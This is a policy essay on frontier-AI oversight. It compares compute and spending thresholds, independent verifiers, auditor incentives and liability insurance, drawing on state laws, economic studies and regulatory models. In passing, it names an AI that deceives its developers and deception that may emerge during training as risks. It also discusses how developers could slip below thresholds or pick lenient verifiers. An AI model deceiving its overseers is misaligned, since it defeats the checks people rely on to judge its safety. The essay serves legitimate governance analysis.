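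The signed law does offer developers some help in court. If the victims of an attack sued a developer, it could cite an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" as relevant evidence, but the audit would not be conclusive, and a jury could still find the developer careless. The June version would have had a commission write its own standards. The signed law instead requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, so audits under quite different standards could count.

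The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405, also became law. The signed version has no such condition. In July, AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was planning to amend it to create a registry of independent AI auditors. AB 1405 would then have covered auditors in general, and SB 813 would have covered the standards they applied and the more expert group among them.

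Technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, writing that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this helped explain why California had never passed an AI auditing requirement. The trade groups had a point, but a state can't expect a profession to develop rules before anyone has a reason to hire its members. A voluntary scheme could help create that demand if enough developers used it.

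Some accounts of SB 813 are out of date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August essay in favour of compulsory insurance for developers, reported that the bill had failed. The essay was describing a version that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. That version did fail, but the governor signed a different version a few weeks after the essay appeared.

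### The other states and the four parts

In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, but Connecticut has a good claim to have been earlier. According to AI Frontiers, a law Connecticut enacted in the spring sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

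The table compares the proposals by the four parts of a standard.

| | Coverage threshold | Required outcome | Method | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | Each government decides | Single within each jurisdiction | Several | Several |
| FRONTIER Act | Several: three tiers, with IVOs only for the top one | Single in wording, but its level is unsettled | Several, within federal minimum requirements | Several |
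| SB 813, certification versions | None: voluntary | Single in wording: "acceptable mitigation of risk" | Several | Several |
| SB 813, June 2026 | None: voluntary | Several: two tiers | Auditors apply the commission's standards | Several |
| SB 813, as signed | None: voluntary | None | Several | Several |

Connecticut's pilot also allows several verifiers, with its limit of five, while Virginia's study sets no rule on any of the four parts.

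All these plans have several verifiers, but only Hadfield and Clark's model clearly requires a single outcome. Licensing private verifiers seems easier to enact than setting a required outcome, since it lets legislators act without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the case for one public goal with several verifiers depends on government making that decision.

TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes, and developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice. The objection is weaker now that California's law no longer defines what it means to exceed the minimum and is voluntary, so developers can ignore it if they find it inconvenient. Conflicting schemes are more likely to confuse people who rely on the results. A certificate from Connecticut and an audit from California could rest on different tests and different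 views of acceptable risk, and a jury would have to decide how much weight to give each.

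## Whether one threshold fits different models and developers

A law has to specify which developers and models verifiers must examine. Laws do this with coverage thresholds, usually based on training compute, the computing power used to train a model. A badly placed threshold imposes strict rules on some harmless models and none on some dangerous ones. If models and companies differ so much that any single threshold would do this, that is a good argument for having several standards.

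### Where the laws draw the line

| Law or bill | Training compute | Company size | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | The legislature |
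| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months: middle tier, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; top tier, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times higher than the European one. It matches a reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Under both the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the total also includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers).

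New York originally chose a different test. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, along with some smaller models trained on their outputs. It defined a large developer by total spending on training such models, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same figures, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed that law on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

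The FRONTIER Act would sort companies differently. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI over three years would be in the bill's middle tier, but it is too small for the heavier duties in the three states. A company that spends $12 billion in that time but earns only $4 billion would probably have some of the most capable models in the world. Its revenue would still keep it out of the top tier, so it wouldn't have to hire an IVO.

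The number of models above each line is hard to determine because companies don't officially publish exact training compute figures for their closed models. California's required transparency report covers a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's line in the coming months. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, is one of the models already above it. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Fewer models exceed the American line. New York will soon have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed with its new oversight office, which will give a count of companies but not of models.

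### Why training compute is only a rough guide to risk

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations above. For several years, developers improved models mainly by increasing parameters and training tokens, so training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do.

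Even then, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in discussing SB 1047, no research singled out models above 10²⁶ as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of that California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Several technical changes have since made it less accurate.

A design called a mixture of experts splits a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time. Training it on as much text as Llama 3 was trained on would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Llama 3's total. The model would fall below even the EU's threshold, despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.

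Reinforcement learning after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) has also become more important. When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later stages took 10% to 20%. Under the American laws, both kinds of training count toward the total, so a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would just exceed 10²⁶. But if an operation of reinforcement learning improves a model more than an operation of pretraining, two models with equal totals can still have very different abilities.

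None of the laws counts the computation a model does when someone uses it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when given more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10²⁶. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That is one company's claim and can't be true of every task, but even a tenfold gain would equal the gap between the European and American thresholds. A user can also divide a task among dozens of small models running together.

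Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, gives the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill covered distilled models if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) has no such clause in its definitions, and neither do California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The EU's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The variant therefore falls under the EU AI Act's basic duties, but not automatically under the extra duties for systemic risk.

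When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses control over how people use the model, so the risk changes even though the compute does not. The AI Act accounts for this by connecting systemic risk with factors that include how a company distributes a model, whether users can remove its safeguards and what tools the model can use, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains.

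Compute is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The model exceeds 10²⁶ only if the operations used to generate the data count. Two states with the same statute could disagree on whether they do, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose a counting method that kept it below.

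In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She noted that newer small models often outperformed much larger old ones. If governments did use thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to change with the technology and combine compute with other measures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler called compute the best available first filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability. But they didn't think compute alone should determine which precautions a developer must take.

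The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a poor measure of danger, while Heim and Koessler want to use it only to pick out models for a closer look. Models such as o3-mini have since strengthened Hooker's argument, because a compute threshold that misses some of the most capable models is also a poor way to choose which ones to examine. But nobody has yet found a model property that works better and that a company can know in advance.

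### One model wrongly included and one wrongly missed

Two hypothetical examples show what can go wrong with a single threshold. A phone company uses an old, inefficient design to train a customer-service model that works in 40 languages, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The company is rich but has spent only $300 million on AI in three years, and its model can provide less information about biology than a good textbook. A start-up with 60 employees uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to distil a much larger model into a small one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and then publishes the weights.

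| Rule | Phone company's harmless model | Start-up's dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Covered, with the heavier duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered, bottom tier only | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered unless the company shows that the model is safe enough | Covered |
| Company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research | Not covered | Not covered |

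No rule in the table classifies both models correctly. New York's abandoned distillation clause wouldn't have fixed this, because the start-up would still have been exempt. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the start-up's model cost about $20 million to train, well above the clause's $5 million threshold, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models.

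No compute threshold can cover the start-up's dangerous model without also covering the phone company's harmless one, which took more compute. The FRONTIER Act nevertheless directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't.

How much this matters depends on what testing a model above the threshold must undergo. Suppose that 10 models exceed 10²⁶ operations and 50 exceed 10²⁵, and that a full assessment costs $100 million, including the cost of delaying a release. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would add 40 assessments, at a cost of $4 billion. If the start-up's model were the only dangerous one, and the epidemic it might cause would do $5 trillion of damage, the lower threshold would be worth it only if assessment reduced the chance of that epidemic by more than 0.08 percentage points. If models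 above the threshold needed only a $2 million screening test, the 40 extra tests would cost $80 million, and the reduction would have to exceed only 0.0016 percentage points.

A law could also use both steps. Screening all 50 models would cost $100 million. If six of them, including the start-up's, showed warning signs, fully assessing those six would cost another $600 million. The $700 million total is less than the $1 billion needed to assess every model above the higher line, which would still miss the start-up's model. This approach depends on a screening test that detects the danger, and a short list of virology questions might not. But the example shows why a low threshold can work well for light duties and badly for heavy ones.

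### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies rather than models. Their sample law covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research into advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier and argue that these companies change much more slowly than their models do.

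Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. A pill usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each drug separately. But a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing its money badly, so regulators also watch the bank as a whole. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a new training method from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. The developer might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the other systems connected to the model. A rule about the properties of individual models would miss much of this risk.

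Regulating companies would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, and the FRONTIER Act requires an official to write criteria for when a change is a "substantial modification". Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities in their models, and report major decisions in between.

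Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would work well for the phone company, which spends too little on AI research to be covered. It would also have covered o1-mini without anyone having to calculate its training compute, provided OpenAI was spending enough. But it would miss the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread to companies behind the frontier, and say that they don't have "any very good answer" to how to regulate those companies. California's legislature similarly found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

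Spending thresholds leave a serious gap because AI abilities tend to become cheaper to develop. If the computing cost of a dangerous model halves every two years, one that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in six years. A spending threshold would then exclude many companies that could build it. Company-based rules are therefore better suited to risks that first appear in the most advanced systems, such as an AI that deceives its developers, than to help with biological weapons, where an older or smaller model might be enough.

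A company might also try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. The American laws in the table all count affiliates together.

Most of these laws already combine compute with company size, but the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both limits. A developer can therefore avoid those duties by staying below either one. If a company spent $12 billion on AI but made all its models efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover it at all. A law that required exceeding only one limit would cover that company, but it would also cover more firms like the phone company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this possibility but don't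 choose between the two versions.

### Tiers, tests and official discretion

Tiers reduce the harm from a misplaced threshold by making each increase in duties smaller. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations faces mainly documentation and copyright duties. Slightly above that, its developer takes on all the extra duties for systemic risk at once, so a developer just below the threshold has a strong reason to stay there. The FRONTIER Act has smaller steps for growing companies, but it bases them on money. That is sensible for deciding who can afford an expensive examination, but a developer's low revenue doesn't reduce the harm if its model contributes to an epidemic.

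A law could apply to any model with dangerous abilities, which would include the start-up's model because it can help a novice make a pathogen. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company might then avoid looking for dangers, since finding one would bring it under the law. Scientists also disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as deception, which may appear during training, before any test.

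This objection is strong against using test results to decide who must test, but much weaker against using them to decide which precautions a tested model needs. A law can require developers to test every model above a low compute threshold, and require stricter precautions only for models with worrying results. A developer that skipped the test would then be breaking the law. The EU has part of this system, because a provider whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The phone company could make that argument, although it would have to gather the evidence.

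The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. If the start-up had needed only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, this power would have been the only way to bring its model under the EU's systemic-risk duties. The Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. By April it had not committed to doing so, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

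The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary less freedom. He or she would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper chips bring many harmless models above 10²⁶ operations. But the most worrying consequence of better algorithms is that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might do what once took 10²⁶. The threshold would then have to fall to cover models with the same ability, and the Under Secretary couldn't lower it, even though the bill directs him or her to consider improvements in algorithms.

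Discretion also makes the law less predictable. A small company may hesitate to release a harmless model if an official could later impose expensive duties on it. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, and it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. A published threshold would keep most of that predictability even if officials had a narrow power to add particular models, provided they had to state their reasons and rely on evidence from tests.

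### Comparing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Even when a law covers the right models, their risks may differ. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework. That month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached Anthropic's first level for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons, but not its second, which concerns new ones. Both models presumably exceed every compute threshold in the table, so a law using any of those thresholds would treat them alike.

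OpenAI's finding about Astra concerns hacking, Anthropic's finding about Opus 5.5 concerns biology, and each company judged its own model by its own scale. The findings do not show how Opus 5.5 would rank on OpenAI's cyber scale or how Astra would rank on Anthropic's biological one, so they do not establish which model is more dangerous in either area. Anthropic has also taken cyber risk seriously in another model, Claude Mythos, limiting access to vetted partners to reduce criminal misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Its biological finding about Opus 5.5 is therefore no evidence that its models are poor at hacking.

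Different scales could make similar models look very different. Suppose two companies' models attempted the same 100 hacking tasks, and one solved 80 and the other 76. If the first company's top level began at 78 and the second's at 90, only the first model would reach the top level, but both would if both companies set the threshold at 75. The companies might also have to give their models the same amount of thinking time and test both with safeguards on or both with safeguards off. They would also need a common rule for doubtful cases, because one company may assign the higher level when it can't rule out a danger, while another waits for positive evidence.

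The two models may really have different strengths, since their developers trained them differently. But these findings can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scales. To find out, an outside examiner would have to apply both companies' tests to both models. If Astra rated as more dangerous at hacking on both scales, that would suggest a real difference. If the two models reached the same level as each other on each scale, the apparent difference came from the scales.

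If models do differ in the harms they could cause, their developers might need different precautions. A developer whose model was unusually good at hacking might restrict its cyber abilities to trusted security teams, while one whose model could help with pathogens might concentrate on blocking biology questions. The acceptable level of risk could still be the same for both companies. One law could set a risk limit for each kind of harm and require developers to take precautions against the harms their models might cause.

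### Whether poor fit is a reason for several standards

Competing private standards would help the phone company, which could choose one designed for customer-service models and avoid pointless tests. They would do little about the start-up, which has no reason to join a voluntary scheme and could choose the least demanding standard if it did. Competing standards therefore correct the less serious of the two mistakes, since wrongly including a model wastes its developer's time and money, but wrongly missing one could lead to deaths among the public.

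Having more than one public threshold is more useful. The American laws would not cover the start-up's model but the EU's would, and the European Commission could warn other governments about anything it learned. The three American states made compliance easier by copying one another's figures, but they lost some of this protection because a model below one state's threshold is now below all three.

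A better single law could therefore fix most of the misfit. It could include a low threshold for a cheap screening test, stricter duties for models that do badly on it, separate duties for companies at the frontier, and a power to add a dangerous model that falls below every threshold. Government would still set the same limits on risk for everyone. Private testers could help find models like the start-up's, especially since anyone can download and examine an open-weight model. They could report their findings to the agency without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

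## Whether competition among verifiers lowers the level of safety

A private tester who reports that a model can help a novice make a pathogen may lose a client. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 let developers choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs). Critics and supporters disagree about whether verifiers will win business by being lenient or by being trustworthy. The nonprofit Fathom hoped for a "race to the top" in safety standards but named a race to the bottom among certifiers as a key challenge in *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, its summary of an interview with Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman.

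### Why leniency can pay

Suppose two verifiers hold the same licence, but one spends three months on each model and fails a quarter of them, while the other spends three weeks and fails hardly any. A developer will usually prefer the second, which costs less, delays the release less and is more likely to approve the model. The public can't tell the two certificates apart until a model causes harm. Developers who choose their own standard drift towards the laxest one for the same reasons, but here both verifiers officially apply the same standard.

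The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but how strong the threat must be depends on how many clients they have. As a rough calculation, if a strict verdict always drives the client away, a verifier with ten equally valuable clients loses a tenth of its business by being strict. Being strict is then in its financial interest if leniency has more than a 10% chance of losing it the licence. For a verifier with two such clients, the chance must exceed 50%. A verifier with only one client would lose all its business by being strict, so even certain revocation would be no worse.

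Frontier AI has few developers, which makes this problem severe. If five developers shared three IVOs, the average client would provide 60% of its verifier's revenue. Adding more IVOs would make each client more important and give a dissatisfied developer more verifiers to switch to. By this reasoning, competition lowers safety unless officials are very likely to catch a lenient verifier or the verifier would lose something else by being lenient.

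### When reputation works

A verifier's reputation could keep it from lowering its standards if large customers come to demand audits, as Miles Brundage expects. If a certified model leaked a bank's account data, the bank would stop trusting the certificate, and developers would have a reason to pay for a better one. Brundage's institute receives money from Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), so some of its backers have an interest in this prediction coming true.

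The prediction is reasonable for common failures. If a lax verifier's clients suffered 300 cases of fraud a year and a careful verifier's suffered 100, anyone with the figures could tell within months which verifier was more careful.

Judging verifiers by their track records is much less reasonable for catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier and a careful one have ten clients each. Each of the lax verifier's clients has a one in 5,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic, and each of the careful verifier's has a one in 50,000 chance. The lax verifier can expect an epidemic among its clients about once in 500 years, and the careful one about once in 5,000. The lax verifier is ten times as dangerous, but both would probably have spotless records for the lifetime of anyone now alive.

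### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay a verifier comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

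The audits were often inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the ordinary system met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just below it. When independent engineers measured emissions at the same plants soon afterwards, 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 ($480), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

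The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a different system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

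False passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

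The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

This is difficult to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the Gujarat engineers could repeat a reading with the same instruments, but two competent examiners can honestly disagree about how much a model helps a novice. Second, Gujarat's regulator punished polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. The FRONTIER Act has no penalty for weak safeguards as such, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less.

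The experiment also changed who chose and paid the auditors without changing how many there were. It is strong evidence that payment by the client corrupts audits, but it doesn't show that competition makes the corruption worse.

### Evidence on competition itself

Research on vehicle emissions tests addresses this question more directly. Bennett and co-authors (2013) found that American testing stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car had failed. Drivers, like AI developers, want to pass, and most of the harm from a lenient test falls on other people. The study didn't assign competitors at random, so areas with more stations might differ in other ways, but one would expect stations to lose these customers if drivers were shopping for a lenient test.

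Credit ratings are a harder test for the reputation argument, because investors eventually see which borrowers default. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third large agency in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. Although the two older agencies had a great deal of reputation to lose, they gave higher ratings as Fitch gained business, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

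Duflo and colleagues describe two other studies that suggest why. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The agency already had the knowledge to give better ratings, so hiring more skilled analysts wouldn't have solved the problem.

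The PIP breast implant scandal shows another way private certification can fail. In Europe, the maker of a medical device chooses and pays a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has designated to certify such products. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality system. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP deceived the certifier, which mainly examined its systems and documents, so the case is weak evidence that competition made the certifier lenient. It better supports the need for unannounced visits and for testing the product itself. An AI verifier could make the same mistake if it read a developer's safety framework without testing the model that customers use.

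### Why Underwriters Laboratories lasted

Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. In AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argued that UL's history supports insurance instead. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest advice about electricity because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt.

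The frequency of failures probably helped too, because electrical fires are common enough for an insurer to learn within a few years which kinds of wiring are dangerous. Unlike with a faulty toaster, most victims of a catastrophic AI failure wouldn't be customers, and there would be few earlier cases to learn from. Weil's account also doesn't establish how much competition UL faced while building its reputation. UL is therefore a good example of successful private certification but weak evidence that competition between certifiers works.

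### A model of the regulators' incentives

A government could also pay private regulators for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways to do this in a regulatory market.

In the model, two companies race to release a new AI system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. The regulator first chooses whether to be thorough or lax, and the companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. In the main example, a thorough regulator earns one unit less than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a lax one catches none. An unsafe company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe company. There are 50 companies and 50 regulators, and over time each group copies its most profitable members.

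The first kind of payment is a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. The government pays the second, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", to every regulator in advance and takes it back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
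|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes a company that responds to supervision. Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters such companies from unsafe behavior, then has no violations to catch, so it loses money and eventually becomes lax. The companies then become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment, while a lax one has to give it back. Even then, regulators in the simulations drifted somewhat toward laxity, because it saved them money once companies had become used to behaving safely.

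This result is also a reason for caution about relying on reputation. Bova and colleagues point out that if people trusted regulators for catching unsafe companies, that trust would work like a bounty. A verifier that deterred all its clients from behaving unsafely would have no one to catch, and so would earn little trust.

Bova and colleagues' model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the danger that worries critics most, which is that companies will choose a lenient regulator. They expected that companies in a free market would probably pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably, but their equations don't include this. The model's market of 50 companies is also very unlike one with about five frontier developers.

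The model also assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If the government discovers a miss only with probability q, a lax regulator keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and thorough work is more profitable only if the payment is more than 1/q times the extra cost of that work. If thoroughness cost $10 million a year and the government noticed one miss in ten, the payment would have to exceed $100 million. If it noticed one in a hundred, the payment would have to exceed $1 billion. Bova and colleagues accept that a regulatory market needs a knowledgeable government that can monitor AI companies for itself.

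Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a single government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. Unlike the market, the government regulator deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society would want to prevent. The market still did better overall, because private regulators gave up in cases where slowing companies down would have done more harm than good. But Bova and colleagues found that such over-regulation matters little once outsiders bear enough of the harm. Their argument for private regulators over a public one is therefore probably weakest for catastrophic risk.

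### Whether revocation is a credible threat

Under Ball's rule, when a private verifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their safe harbour. This is a clever way to make developers care about a verifier's standards, and it might work well if there were many verifiers.

Under a similar rule in Gujarat, the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports for other plants. Auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings, because the regulator did little to check their work and they had little reason to expect these severe penalties.

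With few bodies, officials could also be afraid to use the rule because it is so severe. If one body certified three of the five leading developers and overlooked a serious fault at one of them, revoking its licence would expose the other two to lawsuits over a fault they had nothing to do with. All three would lobby against revocation, and a body with enough important clients could come to rely on that support. Officials would find it easier to start with smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, and to give innocent clients six months to find another certifier before they lost their protection.

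The U.S. House bill gives officials less choice because it requires revocation whenever one of its grounds is met. An official cannot excuse an IVO after finding it at fault, but has a reason not to make that finding. If the only other IVO had no spare staff, revocation could leave a developer unable to meet its legal duty to hire an IVO.

Congress would learn of a shortage of IVOs because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new ones and threats to their independence. But if there were only two IVOs and one was bad, the report could not create a third in time to replace it.

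The bill itself sets financial rules for the annual auditors, who check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework. A developer couldn't make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Even a fixed fee wouldn't solve the main problem, because a developer could still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again.

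Weil objects in AI Frontiers that a government able to second-guess verifiers would have little need to hire them. This is too strong, since checking a sample takes fewer experts than doing all the work. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of auditors' pollution readings was part of a package that led them to report the rest much more honestly. Still, a government can't save money by having no experts of its own.

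### Making insurers the verifiers

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and would replace verifiers with insurers. An insurer would have to pay for the harm if it approved a dangerous developer, but would charge too much and lose the client if it was too cautious. He therefore expects competition to make insurers assess risk accurately instead of leniently.

Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, and neither task requires officials to judge a model. Insurers would hire the technical experts and could demand better security as a condition of cover. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year, with a new assessment after a major change such as the release of a model's weights. Weil notes that insurers have covered new technologies, including satellites and nuclear reactors, before they had records of losses.

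The market for AI insurance is currently weak, which CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes mainly to insurers' inability to see which models their customers run and whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A law that made insurance compulsory could give insurers the right to inspect AI developers, but they would still need qualified inspectors. Some of these would presumably come from the same small group of testing firms, although the firms would now answer to insurers, who lose money when the inspections are wrong.

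Compulsory insurance is a good answer for fraud and data theft, but in the worst catastrophes insurers, like developers, can't lose more than they own. In the earlier example of a one in 5,000 chance each year of a $5 trillion epidemic, an insurer with $100 billion available for claims has an expected loss of only $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm. A rival that ignored epidemics could charge $20 million less and would probably never face a claim for one. Competition among insurers could therefore erode even this small incentive to guard against epidemics.

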